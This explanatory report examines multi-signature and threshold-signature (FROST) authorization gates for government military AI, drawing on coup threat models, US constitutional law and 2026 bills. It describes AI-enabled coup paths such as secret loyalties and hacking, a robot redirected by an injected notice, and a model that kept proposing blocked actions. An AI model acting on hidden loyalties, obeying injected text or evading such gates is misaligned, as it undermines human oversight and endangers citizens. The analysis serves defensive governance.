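# Requiring several officials to sign before government AI carries out high-consequence orders

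## How a system can require several signatures before it obeys

Some researchers propose that government AI systems should carry out the gravest orders only after several officials have independently approved them. Such an order might be to shut down a communications network or send armed drones into the capital. Cryptography can enforce this rule because it lets software check that the right people have approved an order without relying on the word of whoever gives it. This section follows the drone order from the official who gives it to the machine that carries it out.

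In a human army, many people help carry out an order to send out armed aircraft. Staff officers draw up a plan, a commander accepts it, unit officers brief the crews, and the crews arm and fly the aircraft. AI can shorten this chain to an official, a model and the drones. The official speaks or types an order, a language model turns it into a plan (which aircraft, which districts, what they may fire on), and other software turns the plan into flight commands for the drones. Parts of this are already under development. DroneXL (2026), a trade outlet, reports that SpaceX is competing in a secret Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, says the US Defense Department is moving from using language models as office chatbots towards using them in command-and-control decisions.

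### The human check and its limits

Any person in the longer chain can balk, and some have. On 18 May 1989 superiors ordered Major General Xu Qinxian to bring the 38th Group Army, with 15,000 armed troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, into Beijing to enforce martial law. According to the trial transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu answered that the protests were a political matter, suggested that the Politburo, the State Council and the Central Military Commission meet to discuss such a large step, and said he was personally unwilling to take part. Prosecutors said he had used stronger words, some of which he denied.

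Xu's reluctance did not stop the order, which he himself passed on by telephone. According to Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, the leadership decided to strip him of command that same night, fellow officers changed his mind the next day anyway, and the army entered the city without him. Torigian also reports that some in the military believed such an order was legitimate only if Deng Xiaoping, Zhao Ziyang and Yang Shangkun had all signed it. This belief held nobody back. But Zhao, the party's general secretary, had refused to enforce martial law, and his refusal might have stopped the order if the troops had been physically unable to move without all three signatures.

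The law limits this check further. American courts presume that military orders are lawful, and Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) cites rulings that disobedience is not a valid way to contest that presumption unless the order is clearly unlawful. An order to deploy drones would probably not count as clearly unlawful if it came with a plausible legal memorandum.

Still, a leader who needs thousands of people to cooperate runs the risk that some will refuse. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this need for cooperation has limited how repressive autocracies can be, and he fears a drone army with too few "fingers on the button". An obedient machine removes the need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) bases a wider argument about seizures of power on this point. It describes the military AI of its time as designed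 only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. If such a system had been in Xu's place, no one would have hesitated or needed to be replaced.

A system that requires signatures checks how many of the designated people have approved an order and leaves them to judge whether it is right. This avoids much of the difficulty with building machines that can refuse orders. Governments defend military AI by promising that humans will control it, and, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* points out, a machine with the power to refuse conflicts with that promise. Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes, includes this kind of refusal. It compares the model to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse help with illegitimate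 concentrations of power.

### Signatures and the authorization gate

A digital signature lets software confirm who approved a message. Each person or office with the power to approve orders has a secret key, which only they control, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. Both keys are numbers. Signing software uses the secret key and the text of the order to produce a short string, the signature. Checking software then uses the public key to test whether the signature is valid for that order. Without the secret key, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes, even after seeing many signatures on other orders. If one character of the order changes, the old signature fails.

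A signature covers an exact text, so the wording of the order matters. "Secure the government quarter" could describe a patrol or a massacre. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for robots that take their plans from language models, has the operator sign a structured mission instead of a sentence. The mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numeric limits, a time window and the level of approval. A drone order in the same form would list the aircraft, streets, weapons and hours, along with a one-time number to prevent anyone from reusing the approval.

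A signature shows only that someone used a particular key on a particular text. Chepuri and Srivastava state that it does not show the mission to be safe or correctly written, and that it gives little protection when the signed terms are too broad. It also cannot show that the key's holder read the order, understood it, or signed it without being threatened.

An authorization gate then acts on the yes or no. The gate is a component outside the AI model that checks approvals and blocks any action lacking them. For the drones, it would sit between the model and the radio link to the aircraft. The model could produce any plan, but no command would reach the aircraft until the gate had matched it to a validly signed order.

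The gate has to be separate from the model because the model reads text from many sources, and some of that text may be hostile. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a delivery robot authorized to carry a package to Room 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice that redirects deliveries to Room 103. The new route is safe, so a safety filter would let it through, and the model may well treat the notice as an update. In their design, camera images, audio, stored memory and the model's own output can supply observations but cannot change the destination or the number of approvals the mission requires.

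Experiments in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) support this division of labour. Requiring more signers limited which approvals anyone could assemble, but it did not make the models more obedient. One model kept proposing protected actions in cases where no false approval could have passed the check, and it was the gate that blocked them.

A signed record achieves much less without a mechanism that blocks orders lacking the required signatures. *HDP* (2026), a protocol that documents which human delegated what to an AI agent, keeps evidence of the authorization but leaves enforcement to other software. Such evidence might help a court afterward, but it would not stop the drones from flying.

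The gate also has to be simple enough for people to inspect. *Mandato* (2026), a scheme for signed mandates to AI agents, restricts its rule language so that every check finishes in constant time and an auditor can explain each condition in one line. A gate that used a language model to decide whether an approval was good enough would bring back the weakness it was meant to remove. All commands must pass through the gate. If the aircraft also accept commands from a backup console, someone could use it to give orders without the three signatures.

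### Thresholds, and changes to the system itself

Once the gate can check one signature, it can check several. A threshold, or k-of-n rule, requires at least k of n key holders to approve. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) gives a precise version for AI agents: every signer signs the same message, the check accepts only signatures from registered holders, and it rejects a second signature from the same holder, so that one person cannot count twice. (These signatures remain separate, each traceable to its signer, which makes the result a multisignature; other schemes divide one secret key into shares and produce a single joint signature.)

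Suppose the rule for armed drones in the capital is 3-of-5, and the holders are the defence minister, the chief of the defence staff, the attorney general, the speaker of parliament and a senior judge. The president gives the order, and the system drafts the structured text and sends it to all five. The minister and the chief of staff sign within minutes, but two valid signatures have no more effect than none. The gate releases the commands if any one of the other three signs before the time window closes. If all three decline or cannot be found by then, the drones stay where they are.

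The president could still get around the signature requirement by asking for a change to the list of key holders, installing three loyal appointees, and collecting their signatures the same afternoon. Such a change is a reconfiguration, which means a change to the system's model, its rules or the list of people it obeys. A threshold that applies only to orders therefore gives little protection. The rule for reconfigurations should be at least as demanding, because a reconfiguration can determine who uses the system's powers from then on, while an order uses them only once.

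Existing designs cover this only partly. In Chepuri and Srivastava's scheme, normally only an authenticated operator or supervisor can change the approval threshold. That prevents a forged notice on a wall from changing it, but on its own it would still let a single genuine supervisor lower the threshold. Forethought suggests requiring permission from several parties for access to models without guardrails, which is closer to what a state would need.

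All of this exists only on paper and in small prototypes. A brief search of research papers and the web in October 2026 found no deployed government AI system that requires several signatures before it obeys. The search did not cover news archives or official defence documents, and it would have missed any classified system. The research protocols are also new. *HDP*, from April 2026, lets several people authorize an action one after another, but leaves simultaneous approval by a set number of them to a planned later version.

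### Two errors, and how the threshold trades them

A threshold can fail in two ways. Wrongful authorization occurs when an illegitimate order obtains a valid approval because enough keys were stolen, or enough holders were corrupt, coerced or deceived. Wrongful blocking occurs when a legitimate order cannot obtain approval in time. For example, during a drone attack on the capital, the government might be unable to launch its own drones because three of the five holders are asleep or on aeroplanes.

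If each key holder's behaviour is independent of the others', both errors follow from the binomial formula, which gives the chance of a certain number of successes in a fixed number of separate trials. Let p be the chance that any one key is open to misuse when someone attempts an illegitimate order, and let a be the chance that any one holder is reachable in time, and signs, when the order is legitimate. C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i holders out of n. Then:

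Wrongful authorization = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Wrongful blocking = the sum, for i from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The top line adds up every case in which at least k keys go bad, and the bottom line every case in which fewer than k holders answer. Take p as 5% and a as 90%, which are illustrations and not measurements. Under 2-of-3, exactly two bad keys can occur in three ways, each with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, and all three go bad with probability 0.05³. The total is 0.00725, or about 0.7%. The same arithmetic gives the rest:

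| Rule | Illegitimate order obtains approval | Legitimate order obtains approval in time | Legitimate order blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 97% | 3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 99% | 1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 59% | 41% |

The 2-of-3 rule is both more secure and more available than the single key, even though extra security might be expected to reduce availability. It improves both because it adds a second required signature and a spare holder together. Moving to 3-of-5 improves both figures again. Requiring all five signatures makes misuse extremely unlikely but blocks two in five legitimate orders, because a single absence stops an order. Adding spare holders without requiring more signatures makes blocked orders rarer but misuse more likely. If any one of five holders could approve alone, the chance of wrongful authorization would be about 23%.

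These gains depend on each key being fairly reliable on its own. If the chance of misuse per key were 20% instead of 5%, a 3-of-5 rule would let through 5.8% of illegitimate orders, slightly more than a single key with a 5% chance of misuse. The same is true of reachability. If each holder has only a 50% chance of answering before the deadline, as might happen with five minutes' notice at night, 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 rules both succeed half the time, the same as a single key. Below 50%, both rules do worse than a single key.

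The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the five officials act independently, which later cases test. The same president may have appointed them all, the same forged intelligence may persuade them all, and their keys may sit in devices from one manufacturer. A 1% chance of a common-cause failure, meaning one event that unlocks every key at once, would raise the 3-of-5 figure from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

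## The proposal to require several officials for orders to military AI

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups. To prevent such coups, the report proposes rules for how companies and governments may use AI. One rule is that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders should therefore either pass through several officials in the ordinary hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking ones, possibly with judges able to veto them.

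In the first arrangement, each junior officer commands a small group of autonomous weapons, and a general who wants a large force has to go through those officers, as generals do now. In the second, a large group of weapons acts as one coordinated force, but its orders take effect only after several people approve them. Under the proposal, larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers. Only the second arrangement needs a k-of-n rule. The first needs a gate on each group of weapons that checks one officer's signature.

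Suppose a president wants sixty armed drones over the capital. In the first arrangement, ten lieutenants might command six drones each, and each lieutenant who refuses keeps six on the ground. In the second, a 3-of-5 rule releases all sixty or none. Assume, as before, an illustrative 5% chance that any one person would go along with misuse, and that people act independently. The president then has a 40% chance of finding at least one willing lieutenant, but only a 1.2% chance of finding at least three, who would bring at least eighteen drones. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the president has a 0.12% chance of getting all sixty.

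Six drones may be enough for a coup, however. According to the paper, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Coups this small can succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene. The amount of military AI needed for a coup therefore varies, and a limit on how many weapons one person commands has to be very low to do much good.

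### From obedient machines to several approvers

The argument for the rule starts from the concern that obedient machines remove a human check on orders. Davidson and his co-authors expect military AI to face close scrutiny and pressure to follow the law, and they do not assume that armies will knowingly buy machines loyal to one person. But they describe how that pressure could fail. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to demand that the weapons obey. In one of their scenarios, officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that current US law might even allow robots that simply follow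 the commander in chief's instructions.

The report also recommends training military AI to refuse illegal orders, but this gives less protection in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. An AI system usually knows less about current events than a soldier does, and its operators could feed it false reports. A leader with better AI advisers than anyone else could also use them to find the legal argument most likely to get the military AI to comply. A signature rule leaves these judgements to people, and anyone trying to deceive them has to deceive several officials who can telephone each other and watch the news. The report does not make this last point explicitly, but it is the best reason for preferring a signature rule to refusal training alone.

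The proposal's weak point is that it replaces thousands of soldiers with a handful of officials. In the interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, in which Singh argues that soldiers mostly join whichever side they expect to win. A common tactic is to gather the top commanders, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and count on nobody objecting. A signature requirement makes this harder because silence no longer counts as consent and each official has to do something that leaves a record. But if two officials sign in front of the third, the third faces much the same pressure as the commanders in the meeting Singh describes.

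### Which coups the rule would stop

The authors describe four ways to seize power with military AI and a fifth group of more conventional methods. They propose the rule on distributed control as a remedy only for the first way, which they call a flawed command structure. The right-hand column below applies the rule to the others, assuming that an authorization gate enforces it.

| Path to a coup | How it works | Effect of requiring several approvals |
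|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | The weapons obey one leader, who orders them to seize power | Blocks it, unless the leader can obtain the keys or change the list of holders |
| Secret loyalties | A developer builds a hidden allegiance into the weapons' AI | Blocks unapproved commands, unless the same disloyal AI helped to build the gate |
| Hacking | An attacker takes over some weapons and disables others | Little, if the attacker can bypass the gate or steal keys |
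| Secret build-out | A company or official secretly manufactures new weapons | None, since the new weapons have no gate |
| Conventional coups and backsliding | A leader uses AI for propaganda, surveillance or legal manoeuvres | None, since no order to a weapon is necessary |

Other safeguards have to cover the paths this requirement leaves open. Against secret loyalties, the report recommends buying military AI from several suppliers that do not all depend on the same AI developer, and fitting weapons with a remote off-switch that works however the model behaves. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests letting one company's AI control a robot while another company's AI can shut the robot down.

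The rule could also help a coup. Davidson says in the same interview that a plotter might need only 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, provided that the other 90% do nothing during a crisis. Requiring several signatures can cause this inaction. For example, if forces loyal to the government need signatures from three of five officials to defend parliament, the plotter can stop them by detaining three of the officials, without forging or stealing any signatures. The danger is smaller if any one official can order weapons to stand down while several must agree to send them out, but the two officials still free could not launch the defence.

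### What the authors doubt

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call their rules preliminary and are uncertain which would work best. They see a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They also warn that overly cautious rules could have serious drawbacks, which would make them harder to introduce and easier to remove. A president who had to wait for signatures during a missile attack would have a good public argument for abolishing the requirement.

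They give several reasons for trying anyway. Some leaders may be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not dismantle a safeguard first. This seems right, and a leader who does dismantle one at least gives others some warning. Another hope is that powerful people will accept limits while nobody knows who will be in a position to abuse the technology. And a government cannot change some safeguards, such as a supplier's terms of service, without another party's agreement.

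That last reason has weakened in the United States. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. It is unclear whether a built-in signature requirement would count as such a limit, so a company that insisted on one against the Pentagon's wishes would risk losing its contracts.

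The key holders could become a danger themselves. The report discusses appointing a committee to interpret an AI system's rules, and warns that the committee could stage a coup if widely deployed AI deferred to it completely. Three key holders who can both write and approve orders could do the same. It is safer if they can only approve or decline orders that someone else has given, because a coup would then need the president and three holders to act together.

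### What the proposals leave undecided

Forethought's later article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) repeats the idea without developing it. The article lists multi-party authorization among rules that would make it harder to use autonomous weapons against domestic opposition, along with technical guardrails, limits on the autonomous force any one person can command, and geofencing, which confines a weapon to a permitted area. The author cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 as the kind of check that automation could remove, and suggests attaching such rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass each year. The author accepts that some rules may slow adoption, and favours those that reduce military capability only slightly.

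Neither text defines which orders would need several approvals. An automated army might issue thousands of orders a day, and it could not fight if each one needed three signatures. The most natural boundary would be to cover any use of armed systems inside the country. The 2025 report makes a similar but more speculative proposal to forbid autonomous weapons from firing on domestic citizens at all. A boundary based on numbers would be easier to evade, because if the rule covered deployments of more than fifty drones, a president could order forty-nine at a time.

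Neither text gives much detail about which officials must sign or how many. The 2025 report mentions high-ranking officials and a court but gives no threshold. Neither text covers enrolment, the registration of officials' public keys with the gate, so nothing in either proposal would prevent a president from filling the list with loyalists. The closest remedy is in the 2025 report, which suggests that if a country centralized its AI development in one national project, the legislature could approve appointments to the project's top posts and removals from them. A legislature could approve the appointment and removal of key holders in the same way, if the constitution allowed it.

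### Who could lawfully hold a key in the United States

The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but it gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and fund the armed forces, and to make rules governing them. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that presidents usually prevail in practice because courts defer to them on national security. He names exceptions, including *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. No ruling squarely settles whether Congress can make a president's military order depend on someone else's signature.

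Members of Congress are the least likely to qualify as key holders. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a power that let either house cancel the attorney general's decision to allow a deportable immigrant to stay. The Court reasoned that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress had let the comptroller general, whom it could remove, determine budget cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Court held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an official who executes the law in this way. Both rulings count against giving the Speaker of the House a key for military drones, because the Speaker would be deciding on individual military orders without legislation.

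Judges are a more plausible choice, though still a doubtful one. They already approve some executive actions in advance, such as searches and certain kinds of intelligence surveillance, by applying a legal standard to evidence about a particular target. Deciding whether to send drones into a city would involve military and political judgement, which federal courts usually avoid.

Choosing key holders from the executive branch raises the fewest problems with the separation of powers, but these officials depend on the president for their jobs. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order the same evening. A president could similarly replace key holders until enough of them signed. Congress could try to protect them from dismissal,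 but in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The proposal also raises the question of whether any subordinate may overrule the commander in chief. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) Chief Justice Chase wrote separately that Congress may not interfere with the command of the forces or the conduct of campaigns, and a president's lawyers would say that a law letting officials block the president's orders does so. Two-person control of nuclear weapons, the most familiar precedent, does not rebut this objection, because it prevents a lone officer from launching a missile but gives no one a right to veto the president's order.

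The case for a signature rule is strongest for weapons used at home, because Congress has long restricted domestic deployments. The Posse Comitatus Act bars the use of regular forces for law enforcement without express authorization from Congress or the Constitution. If Congress can forbid a deployment outright, it can more plausibly allow one on condition that several officials agree. It could also refuse to fund armed drones that lack a mechanism for requiring those approvals. How far such a condition may go is uncertain. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars, lists the outer limits of Congress's power over AI procurement as an open question. It also raises the questions of whether military AI should contain constraints that commanders cannot easily override, and how to keep an enemy from exploiting them.

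### Approval beforehand and veto afterwards

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress approve some government uses of AI in advance, which it can lawfully do by passing a statute. Congress would first forbid specified types of AI in the government functions most open to abuse. The paper's candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. A president who wanted to use AI for one of these would submit a proposal describing the system, its safeguards, its authorized users and the modifications it may undergo. Congress would then vote on an ordinary bill making an exception. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

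O'Keefe's scheme avoids the problem in *Chadha* because each exception passes both houses and goes to the president. But it covers whole deployments, so a president with an approved drone system could still give each order alone. Congress could prevent this by approving the system only if it requires three signatures from named executive offices before carrying out an order. It could also list any change to those offices as a prohibited modification, so that the same law covers reconfigurations. O'Keefe accepts that Congress is gridlocked and poorly equipped to judge AI systems, and proposes a new office of technical staff to help it. Gridlock remains a serious objection, since a Congress that cannot pass bills would block useful deployments along with dangerous ones.

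The timing of approval also determines who needs a majority. If a deployment is illegal until Congress approves it, a majority in either house can prevent it by doing nothing. If it is legal until Congress objects, Congress has to pass a law to stop it, and if the president vetoes that law, two-thirds of each house must vote to override the veto.

Requiring key holders to approve an order can stop illegitimate orders more reliably than letting them object, because they can't object to an order they haven't heard about. Suppose all five key holders oppose an illegitimate order, but each has only a 50% chance of hearing about it in time. A rule that requires three approvals stops the order every time, because nobody signs. A rule that releases the order unless three holders object stops it only half the time. Letting any one holder block the order raises this to 97%, but then each of the five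 can also block every legitimate order they hear about.

A judicial veto like the one the 2025 report suggests has the same weakness. The scholars writing in Lawfare warn that AI may act too quickly for courts to intervene, leaving injured citizens to seek remedies afterwards. Courts also usually wait for someone to bring a case, and nobody can challenge a secret order before it takes effect. For the veto to stop an order, the gate would have to notify the court and hold the order for a fixed time. The report does not mention such a delay, and even an hour might be too long for an urgent order.

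### Current directives and bills

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires several senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They approve a type of weapon, though, and the directive leaves individual orders to the chain of command. The Forethought policy article notes that the Pentagon could rescind the directive at any time, so a signature rule placed there would depend on the goodwill of the officials it was meant to restrain.

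The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive so that AI systems respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the deadline, still treated the update as pending. A later news search found no published revision, though this does not rule one out. The memorandum's wording fits the arrangement in which orders pass through several officers better than it fits outside key holders, since a judge with a key would be outside the chain of command. Even within the chain, the president can change the route, because federal law sends orders from the president through the defense secretary to the combatant commander "unless otherwise directed by the President".

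Bills introduced in 2026 come somewhat closer. *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, a June news report from NOTUS, describes two by Democratic senators. Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would require senior Pentagon leaders to approve AI for "high-consequence" purposes, including lethal targeting and domestic surveillance. It would also require notice to Congress and bar most fully autonomous weapons. NOTUS does not report how many leaders would have to approve, or whether they would approve each order or only each type of use. Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. She expected the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill to include it. That draft might also forbid autonomous systems to kill without human authorization, which one person could give alone.

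Any law of this kind must also specify which machines it covers. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A signature rule that uses that term might not cover a language model that plans a strike and sends the plan to ordinary guided weapons.

The Pentagon is consolidating its work on autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a single four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept and gives October 2027 as the target for a path to establishing it. By early December an internal memo had set nearer deadlines, according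 to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Hegseth says the command is meant to build autonomous systems and provide them to the rest of the military, so its commander may never direct most of them in combat. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, but confirmation would not give senators any say over later orders.

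## Threshold signatures and the design of a quorum

Neither of Forethought's texts specifies how a machine would combine several approvals. Officials could each sign an order with their own key, or they could hold shares of one secret key and produce a single joint signature. With shares, no official ever has the complete key, so a thief could not steal it from any one of them. One well-documented method for joint signing is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591). The document comes from a research body, the Internet Research Task Force, and states that it is not a standard, although people sometimes call it one.

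### Splitting a secret key

FROST builds on a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, but many lines pass through a single point. To split a secret so that any two of three holders can recover it, a dealer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which three points determine, and higher thresholds need curves of higher degree.

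In this small example, all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The secret is 7 and the dealer picks the slope 3 at random, so the line is 7 + 3x. The defence minister receives 10, the value at x = 1. The attorney general receives 13, the value at x = 2, and a senior judge receives 16, the value at x = 3.

Suppose the minister and the judge, holders 1 and 3, want to recover the secret. Each multiplies their share by a weight that depends only on who is taking part. With two participants, a holder's weight is the other holder's number, divided by the other's number minus their own. This gives the minister 3/(3 − 1), or 3/2, and the judge 1/(1 − 3), or −1/2. Modulo 17, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1. The weights are therefore 27 and −9, which reduce to 10 and 8. Then:

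10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 228 = 13 × 17 + 7

The remainder, 7, is the secret. The minister could not have found it alone, even with more computing power. For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope gives a line through the minister's point, and since the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely.

Officials who used Shamir's method alone to sign orders would have to combine their shares on a device to rebuild the key. Whoever controlled that device could then sign any later order without them.

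### How FROST signs an order

FROST lets the holders use the key without rebuilding it, but someone first has to create the shares. A dealer can do this as above, but the holders then have to trust the dealer to choose good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential and delete them after handing out the shares. A dealer who keeps a copy can sign alone for as long as the key is in use, so the president's office should not have this job. The dealer also publishes values that let each holder check that all the shares lie on the same curve. Without this check, a dishonest dealer could give the judge a useless share, and the judge might not find out until an emergency.

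The holders can also generate the key jointly. Each draws a random line and sends every colleague a point on it. If the minister draws 2 + x, the attorney general 1 + 5x and the judge 4 + 14x, the lines add up to 7 + 20x, which is 7 + 3x modulo 17. The minister adds the three values at x = 1, which are 3, 6 and 1, and gets 10, the same share as before. Nobody knows that the secret is 7, because each holder knows only one of the three starting numbers. RFC 9591 mentions joint generation but does not specify it, so a government would need a separate protocol for it.

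The gate needs a public key that matches the secret one. FROST computes it with an operation that is easy to carry out and, at full size, impractical to reverse on an ordinary computer. In a toy version, the public counterpart of a number x is 64 to the power x, modulo 103. The public key for the secret 7 is then 34. (Anyone could reverse this with a short table, but the secret numbers in one common version of FROST have up to 76 digits.)

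Signing takes two rounds. In the first, each participating holder's device picks two random numbers, called nonces, which it must use only once. It sends their public counterparts, called commitments, to a coordinator, which is a computer that passes messages between the holders. The devices don't need to know at this point which order they will sign.

In the second round, the coordinator sends every participant the text of the order and the full list of commitments. Each device runs the text, the public key and the combined commitments through a hash function, which turns them into a number that nobody can choose in advance. This number is the challenge. The device also merges its two nonces into one blinding number, in a way that depends on the order and on the list of commitments. That dependence stops an attacker from assembling a forgery out of pieces from several signing sessions. Each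 device then computes its partial signature:

partial signature = blinding number + weight × share × challenge

If the challenge is 6 and the blinding numbers are 14 for the minister and 15 for the judge, the minister's device computes 14 + 10 × 10 × 6 = 614, which is 2 modulo 17. The judge's device computes 15 + 8 × 16 × 6 = 783, which is 1 modulo 17. The coordinator adds these to get 3. Someone who held the whole key would get the same result, because the blinding numbers add up to 29, which is 12 modulo 17, and 12 + 7 × 6 = 54, which is also 3 modulo 17. The signature consists of 3 and 72, the public counterpart of 12.

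To verify the signature, the gate recomputes the challenge from the text of the order and checks that 64³ equals 72 × 34⁶ modulo 103. Both equal 9, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the order, the challenge would be different, and with the much larger numbers used in practice, the two sides would almost certainly not match.

*Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that the key stays split even during the computation. Each partial signature contains a single share, hidden by a random number, and the coordinator adds up only the hidden versions. To keep its share secret, a device must use fresh random numbers, called nonces, for each order. If it uses the same nonces for two different orders, other participants may be able to work out its share. A device restored from a backup could reuse nonces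 without its owner noticing.

### What the security proof covers

Cryptographers have proved that FROST signatures resist forgery even if an attacker controls the coordinator and up to k − 1 holders, and can persuade the honest holders to sign other messages. Such an attacker cannot in practice produce a valid signature on an order that no honest holder agreed to sign. The proof assumes that the one-way operation is hard to reverse, that the hash function behaves like a random one, and that the holders received their shares securely.

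In the proof, however, agreeing to sign means only that a device ran the signing procedure. A judge whose family is being held hostage can still produce a valid partial signature, as can a minister whose screen displays a different order from the one the device signs. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check each message rather than let their devices sign whatever arrives, but leave the form of the check to each application. For the drone order, a holder's device could display the aircraft, streets, weapons and hours from the structured text itself and reject any order with a missing field, but it could not verify that the intelligence behind the order was true.

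The condition that no one controls more than k − 1 holders is also more a political assumption than a mathematical one, because no cryptographer can prove that a president controls fewer than three of five officials.

### One joint signature or several named ones

A finished FROST signature looks like the signature of a single person. It shows that enough holders took part but does not identify them. If a drone's control unit already accepts one signature checked against one public key, a government can require a group of officials to produce that signature jointly, without changing the unit.

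A multisignature needs a gate that stores every holder's public key, checks each signature and counts the valid ones, but it shows who signed. After an unlawful deployment, a court or a parliamentary inquiry could see that the minister, the chief of staff and the attorney general had approved it, without having to trust anyone's logs. An official who knows this may think harder before signing. The extra data is negligible, since three ordinary signatures take up 192 bytes and a single FROST signature of the same type takes up 64.

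There is a reasonable case for hiding the signers' names. An official may find it easier to decline if a vengeful president cannot find out who signed, and secrecy makes it harder for a foreign power to choose whom to bribe or threaten. But FROST hides the names only partly, because the coordinator sees which holders respond. If the president's office runs the coordinator, the president learns who cooperated while the public does not. Holders can run FROST without a coordinator by sending their messages to one another, but then every participant learns who the others are.

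A betrayal is harder to recover from when officials hold shares of one key than when each holds a separate key. Suppose three of the five holders secretly combine their shares and give the rebuilt key to the president, who can now sign alone. Removing those three from office does not help, because the gate still accepts signatures made with that key. Three holders of separate keys could also hand theirs over, but the gate could then drop those three keys from its list and keep the other two.

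A multisignature seems the better choice for orders this grave. Public accountability is part of the reason for requiring several officials to sign, and a threshold signature doesn't provide it. A threshold signature does save space and avoid changes to equipment, but neither matters much here.

### Requiring branches as well as numbers

A plain 3-of-5 rule treats all holders alike. If three of the five serve under the president, those three can approve anything by themselves. A government might instead want approval from two of three executive officers and one of two legislative officers. The executive officers could be the defence minister, the chief of the defence staff and the attorney general, and the legislative ones the speaker and the leader of the opposition. (In the United States a legislative key would run into the constitutional objections in *Chadha* and *Bowsher*, but the same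 structure works for any two groups, such as two departments.)

With a multisignature, the gate counts each group separately. With threshold signatures, each branch can have its own FROST key, and the gate can require one signature from each. The rule can also be built into a single key. To split the secret 7 this way, a dealer could write it as 15 + 9, which is 24, or 7 modulo 17. The dealer shares the 15 among the executive officers so that any two can use it, and gives each legislative officer a copy of the 9. Neither branch learns anything about the secret without the other. But FROST as published covers only plain thresholds, so this kind of joint signature would need its own security proof.

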